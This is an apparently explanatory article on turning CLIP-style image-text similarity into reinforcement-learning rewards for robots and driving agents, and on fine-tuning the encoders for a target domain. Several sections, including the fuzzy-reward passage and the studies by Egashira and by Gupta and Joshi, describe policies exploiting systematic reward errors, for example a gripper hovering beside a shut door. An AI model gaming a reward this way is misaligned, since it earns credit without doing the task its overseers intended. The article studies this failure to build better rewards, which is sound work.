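# Adapting Contrastive Image-Text Encoders to a Target Domain for More Accurate Rewards

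## How an image-text encoder gives a reward

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, researchers use such encoders to score how well a camera image matches a sentence describing a goal, then train simulated agents and robots on that score. The score is often inaccurate on images from simulators and robot cameras, so some researchers adapt the encoder by training it, or small layers added to it, on data from the setting where the reward will be used. Most of the core studies date from 2022 to 2024, but *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the score as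 a common choice of reward for robotic manipulation.

### Policy, reward and the door task

Take the door-open task from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm faces a closed door and has to pull the handle until the door stands open. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, and its policy, usually a neural network, turns that observation into an action such as a small movement of the gripper. The agent then receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

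$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the only definition of the task that enters this calculation. If it pays for something other than an open door, training will produce something other than an open door.

The simplest accurate reward is a sparse task reward, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. It is hard to learn from because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never opens the door. Nearly every attempt earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish an attempt that reached the handle from one that went nowhere near it. Engineers usually address this by writing a dense reward, which changes at every step. For example, it might increase as the gripper gets closer to the handle and then as the hinge angle grows. Such code needs the exact positions of the objects,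 which a simulator provides but a camera does not, and someone has to write and tune it again for each task. Learning a reward from human judgements instead takes a large amount of feedback.

### CLIP's two encoders

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a broad range of visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The image encoder is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer that accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each encoder ends in a linear layer that outputs an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the image or text. Image and text embeddings have the same length.

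Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(y)$ for the embedding of text $y$. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}.$$

It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

What makes the similarity meaningful is the loss that CLIP's training minimises. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it under the name InfoNCE for a more general problem: given some context and $N$ candidates, of which one truly belongs to the context, pick out the true one. In CLIP's version, a batch contains $N$ images and their $N$ captions. For each image, the loss treats its own caption as the right answer and the other $N-1$ captions as wrong ones:

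$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_i,y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(x_i,y_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

A symmetric term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ matches each caption against the images, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two terms. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match, so lowering the loss raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more a given difference in similarity affects this probability. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07 and keeping it at or above 0.01. At that lower limit, a caption whose similarity is only 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability. The encoder can therefore distinguish captions well even when their raw similarities differ very little,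 and rewards computed from those similarities also differ very little.

The difficulty of the comparison also depends on the other pairs in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs from across the web. For a photograph of an open door, the other captions in such a batch are mostly about things like dogs, beaches and cars, so recognising a door is usually enough to pick the right caption. Telling an open door from one that is ajar helps only when captions for both happen to fall in the same batch. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal solution's exponentiated score is proportional to $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, which is how much more probable the image is alongside this text than in general. Both probabilities refer to the training data, so the loss hardly constrains the score for an image unlike anything in that data.

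### From similarity to reward

To turn this into a reward for the door task, a person writes a goal sentence $l$, such as "the door is open". The text encoder embeds it once. At every step the simulator or camera supplies an image $o_t$, the image encoder embeds that image, and the reward is the similarity of the two embeddings:

$$r_t^{\text{sim}}=s(o_t,l).$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the environment's reward with this number and left the learning algorithm otherwise unchanged. Others keep the sparse task reward and add the similarity, weighted by $\rho$, so that $r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\rho\,r_t^{\text{sim}}$. The task reward then still marks the real goal, and the similarity helps guide the agent toward it.

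The name similarity reward also covers rewards derived from the cosine. In the variant that Rocamonde and colleagues call goal-baseline regularization, the user adds a sentence for the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot" beside the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward is

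$$1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2 .$$

With $\alpha=0$, this equals the plain cosine similarity. As $\alpha$ grows towards 1, the formula discards more of the image content, such as the colour of the floor, that does not lie along the direction from neutral state to goal. This direction is not guaranteed to capture everything relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune.

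All these versions score one still image at a time, and a still image can show that a door is open but not that someone is opening it. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) therefore word the goal as a description of an end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", rather than as a command. They report that scoring a frame takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for methods in which a larger model first captions the frame. This difference matters because training can involve millions of frames.

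With this method, one sentence replaces reward code, demonstrations or labels, and a new task needs only a new sentence. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same work for the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the method as a way to avoid both hand-written rewards and large amounts of human feedback. The reward is called zero-shot when the encoder has had no training on the target domain. Zero-shot rewards have worked on some tasks and failed on others. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that, however good the encoder is, the reward will be wrong if the sentence leaves out part of what the person wants. For example, "The door is open" does not specify how far the door should open or that its hinges should stay intact.

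### The domain gap

CLIP learned from web images, which differ from a rendering of a robot arm in front of a grey box with a handle. This difference between the images an encoder was trained on and those it must score is called the domain gap. For example, Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is lower than the accuracy of a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. When they searched the training data for similar pictures, they found almost none. They also reported that CLIP was near random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo, which web captions seldom mention. A robot reward depends heavily on such distances, like the one between a gripper and a handle.

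A scene's appearance can strongly affect whether training succeeds. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, success rose from 36% to 91% after they changed only the scene's textures, making them more realistic. In the Meta-World images that Zhou and colleagues examined, CLIP's embeddings grouped by camera viewpoint rather than by task. The researchers also compared images from five tasks, including door-open, with the five instructions, and the correct pairs scored only slightly higher than the wrong ones. With a fixed camera, the viewpoint adds roughly the same amount to every frame, so it does little harm to their ranking, but the remaining difference between a closed door and an open one may still be small.

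### Fuzzy rewards and random noise

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) popularised the term "fuzzy reward" in this setting for a reward that captures the rough meaning of a task but is wrong about details that decide success. In the paper's door-open example, the arm moved to where the gripper should end up once the door is open, but it never touched the handle. The image looked roughly right because the arm was in its final position, but the door was still shut.

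It is tempting to think of such errors as noise that will average out over many attempts, but they behave differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the line this way: an error is random if, once the true outcome is fixed, it does not depend on what the agent did, and systematic if it does. Suppose a reward wrongly pays for a failure with probability $\rho^+$ and wrongly withholds payment for a success with probability $\rho^-$, in both cases at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training, write the expected reward as

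$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the one the agent receives. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.3$, failures earn 0.1 on average and successes 0.7. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, so learning is slower, but success still pays better and no trick earns more than actually succeeding.

An encoder's errors are repeatable because it always gives the same image the same score. In a door-opening task, if the encoder gives a high score to an image of a gripper hovering in the right place beside a shut door, a policy can learn to hover there and reliably collect the reward. Training then makes these wrongly scored images more common, so the error rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

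Egashira and colleagues observed this in a controlled experiment with language models doing arithmetic. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of training, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. Moderate random errors mostly just delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the wider literature that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They add that a systematic error does this damage only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The mechanism requires only a repeatable error and an agent that can reach it, so it should carry over to robots, although the percentages will not.

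### Two kinds of error, and two measures

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used video games and grid worlds to compare false positives, which reward behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, with false negatives, which give no reward for behaviour that does. They started from a reward that was correct by construction, then either removed some of the deserved rewards or added small, one-off undeserved ones. Adding undeserved rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than removing deserved ones. Huang and colleagues caution that their tasks were long and had very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the difference, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

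A similarity is a continuous number, so counting errors requires a threshold: call a frame or an attempt rewarded if its score exceeds some value. With TP for rewarded successes, FP for rewarded failures and FN for successes without a reward,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of rewarded cases that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that are rewarded. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall.

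Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a door reward fires on 80% of successes and 10% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the reward fires on 80 successes and 90 failures, a precision of 47%. Early in training, when the policy succeeds only 10 times in 1,000, the same reward fires on 8 successes and 99 failures, and precision falls to about 7%. A precision figure should therefore be reported with the source of the attempts, since a figure measured on expert recordings can greatly overstate the reward's precision for a policy that is just starting to learn.

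### Where corrections come from

Adaptation needs in-domain data, meaning data from the environment where the reward will be used, and researchers have drawn it from three sources. The first is captioned images and demonstrations (recordings of the task done properly), which make the encoder's training data more like the images it has to score. The second is labels that mark attempts as successes or failures. These relate directly to precision and recall, and they can specify details that the goal sentence leaves out, such as how far the door must swing. The third is the policy's own training, which produces frames that the current policy reaches, including those where a shut door gets a high score.

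## Checking the reward before adapting it

Some tasks need no adaptation, so it makes sense to test the zero-shot reward before collecting training data. The easiest test is to plot the reward along a successful attempt. Comparing the scores of successes and near misses takes more work, and training a policy briefly and watching what it does takes the most.

### Plotting the reward along a successful attempt

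The plot needs one recording of the task done properly, such as a scripted controller opening the door. The encoder scores each frame against the goal sentence, and the scores should rise as the task progresses. Small dips do little harm, but a curve that peaks halfway gives the agent an incentive to stop there.

A rank correlation turns the curve into a number. Number the $n$ frames in order of time, rank them again from lowest score to highest, and let $d_i$ be the difference between frame $i$'s two positions. If no scores tie, the correlation is

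$$c = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It equals 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before, −1 if the score falls throughout, and about 0 if score and time are unrelated.

Fu and colleagues drew such a plot in 2024 for a Meta-World task with the instruction "press a button from the top", comparing the similarity with the gripper's distance from its goal during an expert's attempt. The similarity reflected some aspects of the task but did not track the arm's progress. Their encoder was LIV, a version of CLIP trained further on videos of people handling objects in kitchens, and that training had not solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 and found that the score often dropped as the arm neared the button.

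A newer encoder did no better. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) tested the base-size version of SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, on 50 expert attempts at each of three Meta-World tasks. Without adaptation, the average correlation was −0.18. For pressing a button, seen from one of the three cameras, it was −0.73, so the reward mostly fell as the arm did the right thing. The goal sentences were commands such as "press the button", and descriptions of the finished state might have scored better.

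A rising reward curve on an expert recording is only weak evidence that the reward is accurate, because the recording contains no failures. A reward that rose only because the arm was reaching toward the door would pass this test and still be high when the door stayed shut.

### Comparing successes with near misses

A near miss is an attempt that ends close to the goal without reaching it, such as a gripper resting beside the handle of a shut door. Suppose a robot makes six attempts at the door, and the encoder gives their final frames these invented scores:

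| Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|
| Door open | 0.271, 0.262, 0.248 |
| Near miss | 0.265, 0.251, 0.244 |

There are nine ways to pair a success with a failure. The success at 0.271 scores higher than all three failures, the one at 0.262 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.248 scores higher than one. The reward therefore ranks 6 of 9 pairs correctly, or 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

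All six scores lie within 0.03 of each other, which is not a fault in itself because rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would not change their order. The problem is that the near miss, at 0.265, scores higher than two of the three successes and higher than the successes' average of 0.260. A policy that learned to repeat the near miss would therefore receive more reward than one that opened the door and got a typical score for a success. A threshold high enough to exclude the near miss gives perfect precision but rewards only one of the three successes.

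Six attempts are also too few to judge the reward by. A random ordering would get at least 6 of the 9 pairs right 35% of the time, so a reliable test needs dozens of attempts.

The failures should resemble those that a learning policy will produce. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected such failures by training a policy on each task and saving attempts from different stages of training. They sorted the attempts into failures, near-successes and successes, then checked whether the average reward ranked the three groups correctly. On 17 Meta-World tasks, unadapted LIV had a rank correlation of −0.32 with the correct order, so it tended to give worse attempts higher rewards. Roy and colleagues ran a similar test on single frames, using 10,000 pairs per task from random and mediocre attempts. SigLIP 2 picked the better frame 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

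### Training a policy for a short time

The most direct test is to train a policy on the similarity reward and plot that reward beside the true success rate, measured by the simulator or by a person viewing recordings. If the reward climbs while success stays at zero, the policy has probably found a way to earn reward without doing the task.

Fu and colleagues' door example, in which the gripper goes to its final position without touching the handle, came from this kind of test. They traced the gripper's path under an expert policy and under a policy trained with the similarity reward. The second policy got stuck in that position. On a window-closing task, the gripper also approached the window but never touched its handle. The paper is inconsistent about whether training also included the sparse task reward. This matters little for the door, because the policy never succeeded during training,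 so the task reward would always have been 0.

A poor ranking score does not always predict a failed policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, ran both tests with CLIP. For each task they asked which of two images was closer to the goal, over 100 comparisons, and they also trained policies on the CLIP reward:

| Task | Comparisons correct | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 67% | 100% |
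| Straighten a rope | 54% | 100% |
| Carry a glass of water | 48% | 0% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 56% | 100% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 47% | 67% |
| Open a drawer | 7% | 33% |

CLIP's 7% on the drawer task is far below chance, meaning it nearly always preferred the wrong image. The images did contain the needed information, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can reason about two images in words, got 84% right. Yet some training on the CLIP reward still produced a policy that opened the drawer. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint from each of three runs, so a policy that succeeded for a while and then got worse could still score well. The evaluation was also small, with five attempts per checkpoint. A poor ranking score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself justify the effort of adaptation.

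A training run can also make a poor reward look good. In the standard cart-and-pole task, an episode ends as soon as the pole falls. Longer episodes then accumulate more reward, so any positive reward teaches the agent to balance the pole. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule so that success would depend on CLIP's scores.

### Where the unadapted encoder worked

Rocamonde and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for using the encoder without adapting it. Their 2023 experiments started with two simple control problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the CLIP reward peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was too irregular elsewhere to learn from. After they added realistic textures to the car and mountain and applied goal-baseline regularization, the reward rose along the slope.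 Agents then solved both problems every time with most regularization strengths, but MountainCar without the textures remained unsolved.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The researchers used the first wording they tried, trained for 10 million steps, and picked the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four runs. One of them then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round.

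Encoder size made a large difference. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel with four CLIP models. The three smaller ones gave 0% success and the largest, ViT-bigG-14, gave 100%, although with only two runs per model. They also measured each reward's EPIC distance, a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. For a task where each image either shows the goal or does not, it reduces to

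$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ here is the ordinary correlation between the scores and the human labels, coded as 1 and 0. A perfect match gives 0 and an uninformative reward gives 0.71. The six door scores above have a correlation of 0.36 and a distance of 0.57. In the kneeling experiment, the distance improved smoothly with encoder size, but success jumped from nothing to 100% between the two largest models. Measuring the reward on labelled images can therefore show which of two encoders is better without showing whether either is good enough.

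Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also used CLIP without adaptation, but made the reward a yes-or-no decision. They compared the goal sentence $l$ with other goals $l'$ from the same environment:

$$p_t=\frac{\exp\big(s(o_t,l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(s(o_t,l')/\tau\big)}.$$

The agent received a reward of 1 if $p_t$ exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. CLIP learned to make the same kind of comparison in training, and this comparison can turn small differences in similarity into a clear decision. However, it requires a list of alternative goals that includes the likely mistakes. Comparing "lift the cup" with "lift the ball" helps identify the object but does little to show whether the cup has left the table.

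Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward, including on goals held out from training. The CLIP reward was consistently somewhat inaccurate, but the researchers never saw it keep rising while the true reward fell, though they note that this holds only within their training budget. Each episode also ended at the first reward, so an agent could not collect the same false reward twice in one episode. Increasing the encoder from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both the precision-recall curve on recorded attempts and the performance of agents trained on the reward.

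### Why poses may be easier than manipulation

One likely difference is how much of the image changes. Kneeling changes the outline of the largest object in view, while a gripper touching a handle may alter only a few pixels. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang and colleagues scored frames taken 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the way through six successful episodes. The score rose on 13 of 18 steps, but it rose on every step in only two episodes. The rise was clearest for large changes, such as a drawer opening or a four-legged robot walking to a target, and noisier for inserting a peg or stacking cubes. Their encoder divides an image into squares 32 pixels wide, so a thin peg can fall within a single square. The humanoid results fit this explanation, since hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing.

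Captions probably matter as well, because people often label photos with words like "kneeling" or "lotus position" but seldom mention whether a hand is touching a handle. Pose is also enough to show that a humanoid has completed a kneeling task, whereas an arm may reach its final position without having opened the door.

These explanations are hard to separate from the effect of encoder size. The manipulation tests by Fu, Roy, Chen and the *Reward-Zero* team all used encoders smaller than the one that succeeded at kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to overcome most of the failures they saw. Fu and colleagues expect larger models to make rewards less fuzzy but doubt that they will remove the problem, because a zero-shot encoder has never trained on the target task. The SigLIP 2 results show that a newer encoder does not necessarily give a better reward, but they do not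 show whether a larger one would. Baumli and colleagues' success with lifting and placing shows that these rewards can sometimes work for handling objects. Their agents saw the house in first person, so an object filled more of the image as the agent approached it.

### Cheaper remedies to try first

Changing the wording of the task sentence is easy. In the Android tasks, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because web captions describe what an image shows. But rewording can't make the encoder recognize a distinction it misses. Rocamonde and colleagues tried other sentences for their three unsuccessful poses without much improvement. In *ReWiND*, Zhang and colleagues tested four wordings per task, and unadapted LIV's average correlation with progress was only 0.03.

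A related option is to penalise images that look like the start of the episode. The *Reward-Zero* score does this with one extra image, $o_0$:

$$\Phi(o_t)=0.7\,s(o_t,l)-0.3\,s(o_t,o_0).$$

Here $s(o_t,o_0)$ is the similarity between two image embeddings. The penalty is largest at the first frame, so almost any visible change tends to raise the score, whether or not it helps complete the task. Near misses are therefore a better test of the score than a recording of a successful attempt, which is easier to pass.

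**Camera angle.** In Roy and colleagues' drawer-opening task, the correlation between reward and progress was −0.57 with one camera and 0.20 with another. Averaging the scores from all three cameras gave −0.29, so choosing a good view worked better than combining them. For the button task, even the best view gave a negative correlation. For the kneeling humanoid, replacing a camera that followed the body with a fixed one angled slightly down raised success from 91% to 100%.

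**Rendering.** More realistic textures turned failure into success in MountainCar and accounted for most of the improvement in kneeling. This remedy mainly suits simulators, where a person can change the scene's appearance without changing the task.

Using a larger encoder requires no labels but takes more computing power, since the encoder has to score every frame used in training. Rocamonde and colleagues spread rendering and scoring over four GPUs. Repeating the near-miss comparison with each candidate encoder takes much less computing power than training a policy with each.

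If near misses still score higher than successes after these changes, and a short training run produces a policy that achieves near misses instead of successes, adaptation is worthwhile. The attempts recorded for the comparison are already labeled as successes or failures, so they can serve as the first in-domain data.

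## Fine-tuning on captioned images

The most direct way to adapt an encoder is to continue its original training on images from the target domain. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, so the new data takes the same form. A rendering of the robot arm might come with the caption "the gripper is beside the handle and the door is shut". The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect images of the scene in many different states, including failures.
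2. Caption each image, mentioning the details that decide success.
3. Start from the pretrained weights and continue minimising the InfoNCE loss on the new pairs.
4. On captioned images held back from training, choose the similarity above which the agent receives a reward.

Varied images matter in the first step because the encoder can use any visual cue that predicts the caption. Suppose the gripper reaches its final position only in images where the door is open. The gripper's position then predicts the caption "the door is open", and the encoder needn't learn anything about the door. Images of a gripper in that position beside a shut door remove this shortcut.

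Fine-tuning can work with far less data than the original training because it compares each image with more relevant wrong captions. Most of the wrong captions in CLIP's web batches were about unrelated subjects. When a batch comes from one robot scene, every caption mentions the same few objects, so the encoder can lower the loss only by telling their arrangements apart.

The fourth step is necessary because InfoNCE does not determine how high the similarity of a matching pair should be. Adding a constant $c$ to every similarity in a batch changes nothing:

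$$\frac{e^{(s_i+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so two equally good encoders may need different thresholds.

### Captions from the simulator's state

In a simulator, a program can write the captions. Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red, a blue and a green object. Unadapted CLIP often gave right and wrong descriptions of an image very similar scores, so they used a program to caption images based on the objects' positions in the physics simulator. The nine possible captions were "The robot is grasping X" for each of the three objects and "The X is on top of Y" for each of the six ordered pairs.

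Each tenfold increase in the number of pairs raised precision and recall by roughly the same amount. About 1,000 pairs were enough for these tasks, and a threshold of 0.8 worked best after fine-tuning.

Di Palo and colleagues preferred high precision to high recall because of how they trained the policy. A language model split each task into sub-goals, such as grasping the red object and placing it on the blue one. After each episode, the encoder compared the images with the sub-goals. If any similarity exceeded 0.8, the system saved the episode up to that point, and the policy learned by imitating the saved episodes. A false positive therefore added a failed attempt to the examples the policy copied, while a false negative only left out a good example, which more episodes could replace.

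False positives are a particular risk early in training, when real successes are rare. An arm moving at random needed about 1,000 steps to stack one object on another, so wrongly accepting even 1% of the images without a successful stack would give about 10 false rewards for each true one.

A program that can read the objects' positions to write a caption could also use them to compute the reward. A few lines of code could have checked each sub-goal in the simulator without error. The policy even received those positions as its input, instead of images. Di Palo and colleagues' agent learned much faster than one trained only on the sparse task reward. On the task of stacking all three objects, which takes a random policy more than a million steps, the other agent had not received any reward. This comparison shows that rewarding sub-goals helps, but not that CLIP detects them better than code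 would.

Fine-tuning could produce a reward that also works where object positions are unavailable. Di Palo and colleagues report that their encoder, fine-tuned only on simulator images, correctly matched captions to real images of a robot arm and of a human hand. It could list the sub-goals a person reached in a stacking video, even though the captions still said "the robot". That would let researchers produce captions in simulation with little effort and use the reward on a real robot. However, Di Palo and colleagues give no accuracy figure for real images, and they trained and tested their policies only in simulation.

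They also acknowledge that the tasks used the same objects as the fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether the encoder could judge a stack that included a new object. For the nine original sentences, an ordinary image classifier with nine outputs might have worked as well. A text encoder has the advantage of accepting other sentences, but the experiments did not test this.

### Captions from saliency maps and geometric rules

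In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) wrote captions without using the simulator's state. They found that CLIP was good at identifying which objects were in an image but poor at judging how those objects were arranged. For example, its similarity to "yellow object close to a blue object" rose as the two objects approached each other, then dipped in the image where they were closest. The researchers used CLIP's ability to identify objects to produce data for training it to judge their arrangement.

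They began with images of random arm movements and random object positions. To locate each object, they gave CLIP a phrase such as "red block" and applied Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map highlighting the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's score. They took the brightest point on the map as the object's position. Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, had failed to find the blocks at all.

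Simple rules then turned the positions into captions. With $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing upwards, object 1 is "on top of" object 2 if

$$|x_1-x_2|<\epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_2<y_1<y_2+\epsilon_2.$$

The first condition requires the objects to line up vertically, and the second requires object 1 to be a little higher. Other rules covered left, right, below, between, in front, behind, close to and inside. Mahmoudieh and colleagues then trained the encoder on the captioned images with a contrastive loss. To avoid a threshold, they compared the goal sentence with alternative sentences and gave a reward of 1 only if the goal had the highest similarity.

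The adapted reward was tested on three tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing the yellow block to the right of the red one. The comparisons included an oracle reward, which used the objects' true positions to decide whether the task was complete, and VICE, which learns a reward from images of the finished task. Averaged over three runs per task, agents trained on the adapted reward did as well as those trained on the oracle reward or VICE. The unadapted CLIP reward failed on all three tasks.

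This is good evidence for the whole method, but it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The reward from the unadapted encoder was the raw similarity, whereas the reward from the adapted encoder was a yes-or-no comparison with other sentences. Switching to the comparison can help on its own, as Baumli and colleagues' results with unadapted CLIP suggest. A fairer test would have used the same comparison with both encoders.

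"Zero-shot" in the title means that the user supplies no demonstrations, goal images or environment rewards. The encoder is still adapted to the target domain by training on images from it. Someone also has to know in advance which noun phrases users will use for the objects, write the geometric rules and choose their tolerances. The method needs a second camera at the side to judge "in front of" and "behind", and one tilted down at 45 degrees for "close to" and "inside".

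As with Di Palo and colleagues' captions, the rules could have provided a reward directly, this time from camera images. Mahmoudieh and colleagues did not compare the trained encoder with that simpler option. Training on many captions may average out some mistakes in the saliency maps, but it can also teach the encoder any mistake that occurs regularly. For example, a map has a brightest point even when one block completely hides another, so the rules can produce a definite caption from a meaningless position. Mahmoudieh and colleagues do not report how many captions were correct.

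The rules also limit which tasks the method can handle, because they describe where objects are relative to each other, and a door can open without its centre moving far. Mahmoudieh and colleagues list object states, such as a closed door, as future work.

### Captions that name the right action

A caption can also describe what the agent should do. In *CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024), the agent controls the speed of a simulated car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. The researchers collected 500 images of the intersection, paired each with a one-sentence instruction, and trained only the last layer of CLIP on these pairs.

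During reinforcement learning, CLIP compared the current image with three instructions to drive slower, maintain speed or drive faster. If the agent's action matched the highest-scoring instruction, the agent received a bonus of 1.2 times the similarity. The simulator also rewarded an efficient speed and reaching the destination, and penalised collisions.

The effect depended on the learning algorithm. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and picks the best, while PPO adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. Over 100 test episodes for each setting, the success rates were:

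| Other vehicles at start | DQN | DQN with CLIP | PPO | PPO with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 96% | 78% | 38% |
| 3 | 56% | 84% | 60% | 38% |
| 6 | 50% | 72% | 56% | 26% |

The drop for PPO came from timeouts rather than crashes. With one other vehicle, the CLIP reward reduced PPO's collisions from 22% to 8%, but the car ran out of time in 54% of episodes. Doroudian and Taghavifar attribute this to uneven driving, and they found that the PPO agent often did not follow CLIP's suggestions. Training was also short, since 8,000 steps at one decision per second equal fewer than 270 full-length episodes. The results include no measure of variation between training runs. The same reward might help PPO with more training or a different bonus weight.

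No run used unadapted CLIP, so the table compares having a CLIP bonus with having none and cannot show how much the 500 captions contributed. The captions also changed what the reward measured. They recorded a person's judgement about the right action, so the bonus rewarded the agent for agreeing with that judgement, whether or not doing so led to a successful turn.

Qu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale in *Found-RL*, fine-tuning an open-source version of CLIP for 10 epochs (passes through the data). A program wrote the captions from the simulated car's speed, its route command and the action taken by an automated expert driver. The researchers had recorded about 1.37 million steps of this driving.

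With four speed ranges, six route commands, six throttle or brake actions and five steering actions, there were 720 possible captions. A single overhead image does not show how fast the car is moving, so the reward used the known speed and route command to select the 30 captions that fit. It then calculated

$$r_t=\max\Big(0,\;P(a_t)-\max_{a\notin\mathcal{N}(a_t)}P(a)\Big),$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ among the 30 captions, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $\mathcal{N}(a_t)$ contains that action and similar ones. An agent that brakes hard therefore loses nothing because "braking" also scores highly. The system compared this margin with its recent average, limited the result to between −1 and 1, and added it to the simulator's own reward.

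On 20,000 held-out images, most of the encoder's mistakes were between strengths of the same action, such as "braking" and "braking hard". It rarely confused left with right, a common error for CLIP-style encoders. However, all 30 captions contained the correct route command. A command to turn left may have made "turning left" more likely, whatever the image showed.

The effect on driving was mixed. Adding the CLIP reward to DrQ-v2, an algorithm for learning from images, raised success from 38% to 57% on one benchmark, averaged over three runs. On a second benchmark, success went from 66% to 65% in the training town and from 77% to 71% in a new town, but the agent hit fewer vehicles per kilometre in both towns. Qu and colleagues did not test an unadapted encoder either, so the contribution of fine-tuning is unknown.

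### Captions written by people

People can caption real images for which no simulator state exists. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) collected such captions for recordings of a robot in an office kitchen. Their method, DIAL, uses CLIP to label demonstrations for imitation learning rather than to reward a policy. Their work is still useful evidence because they measured label accuracy and compared encoders with and without fine-tuning.

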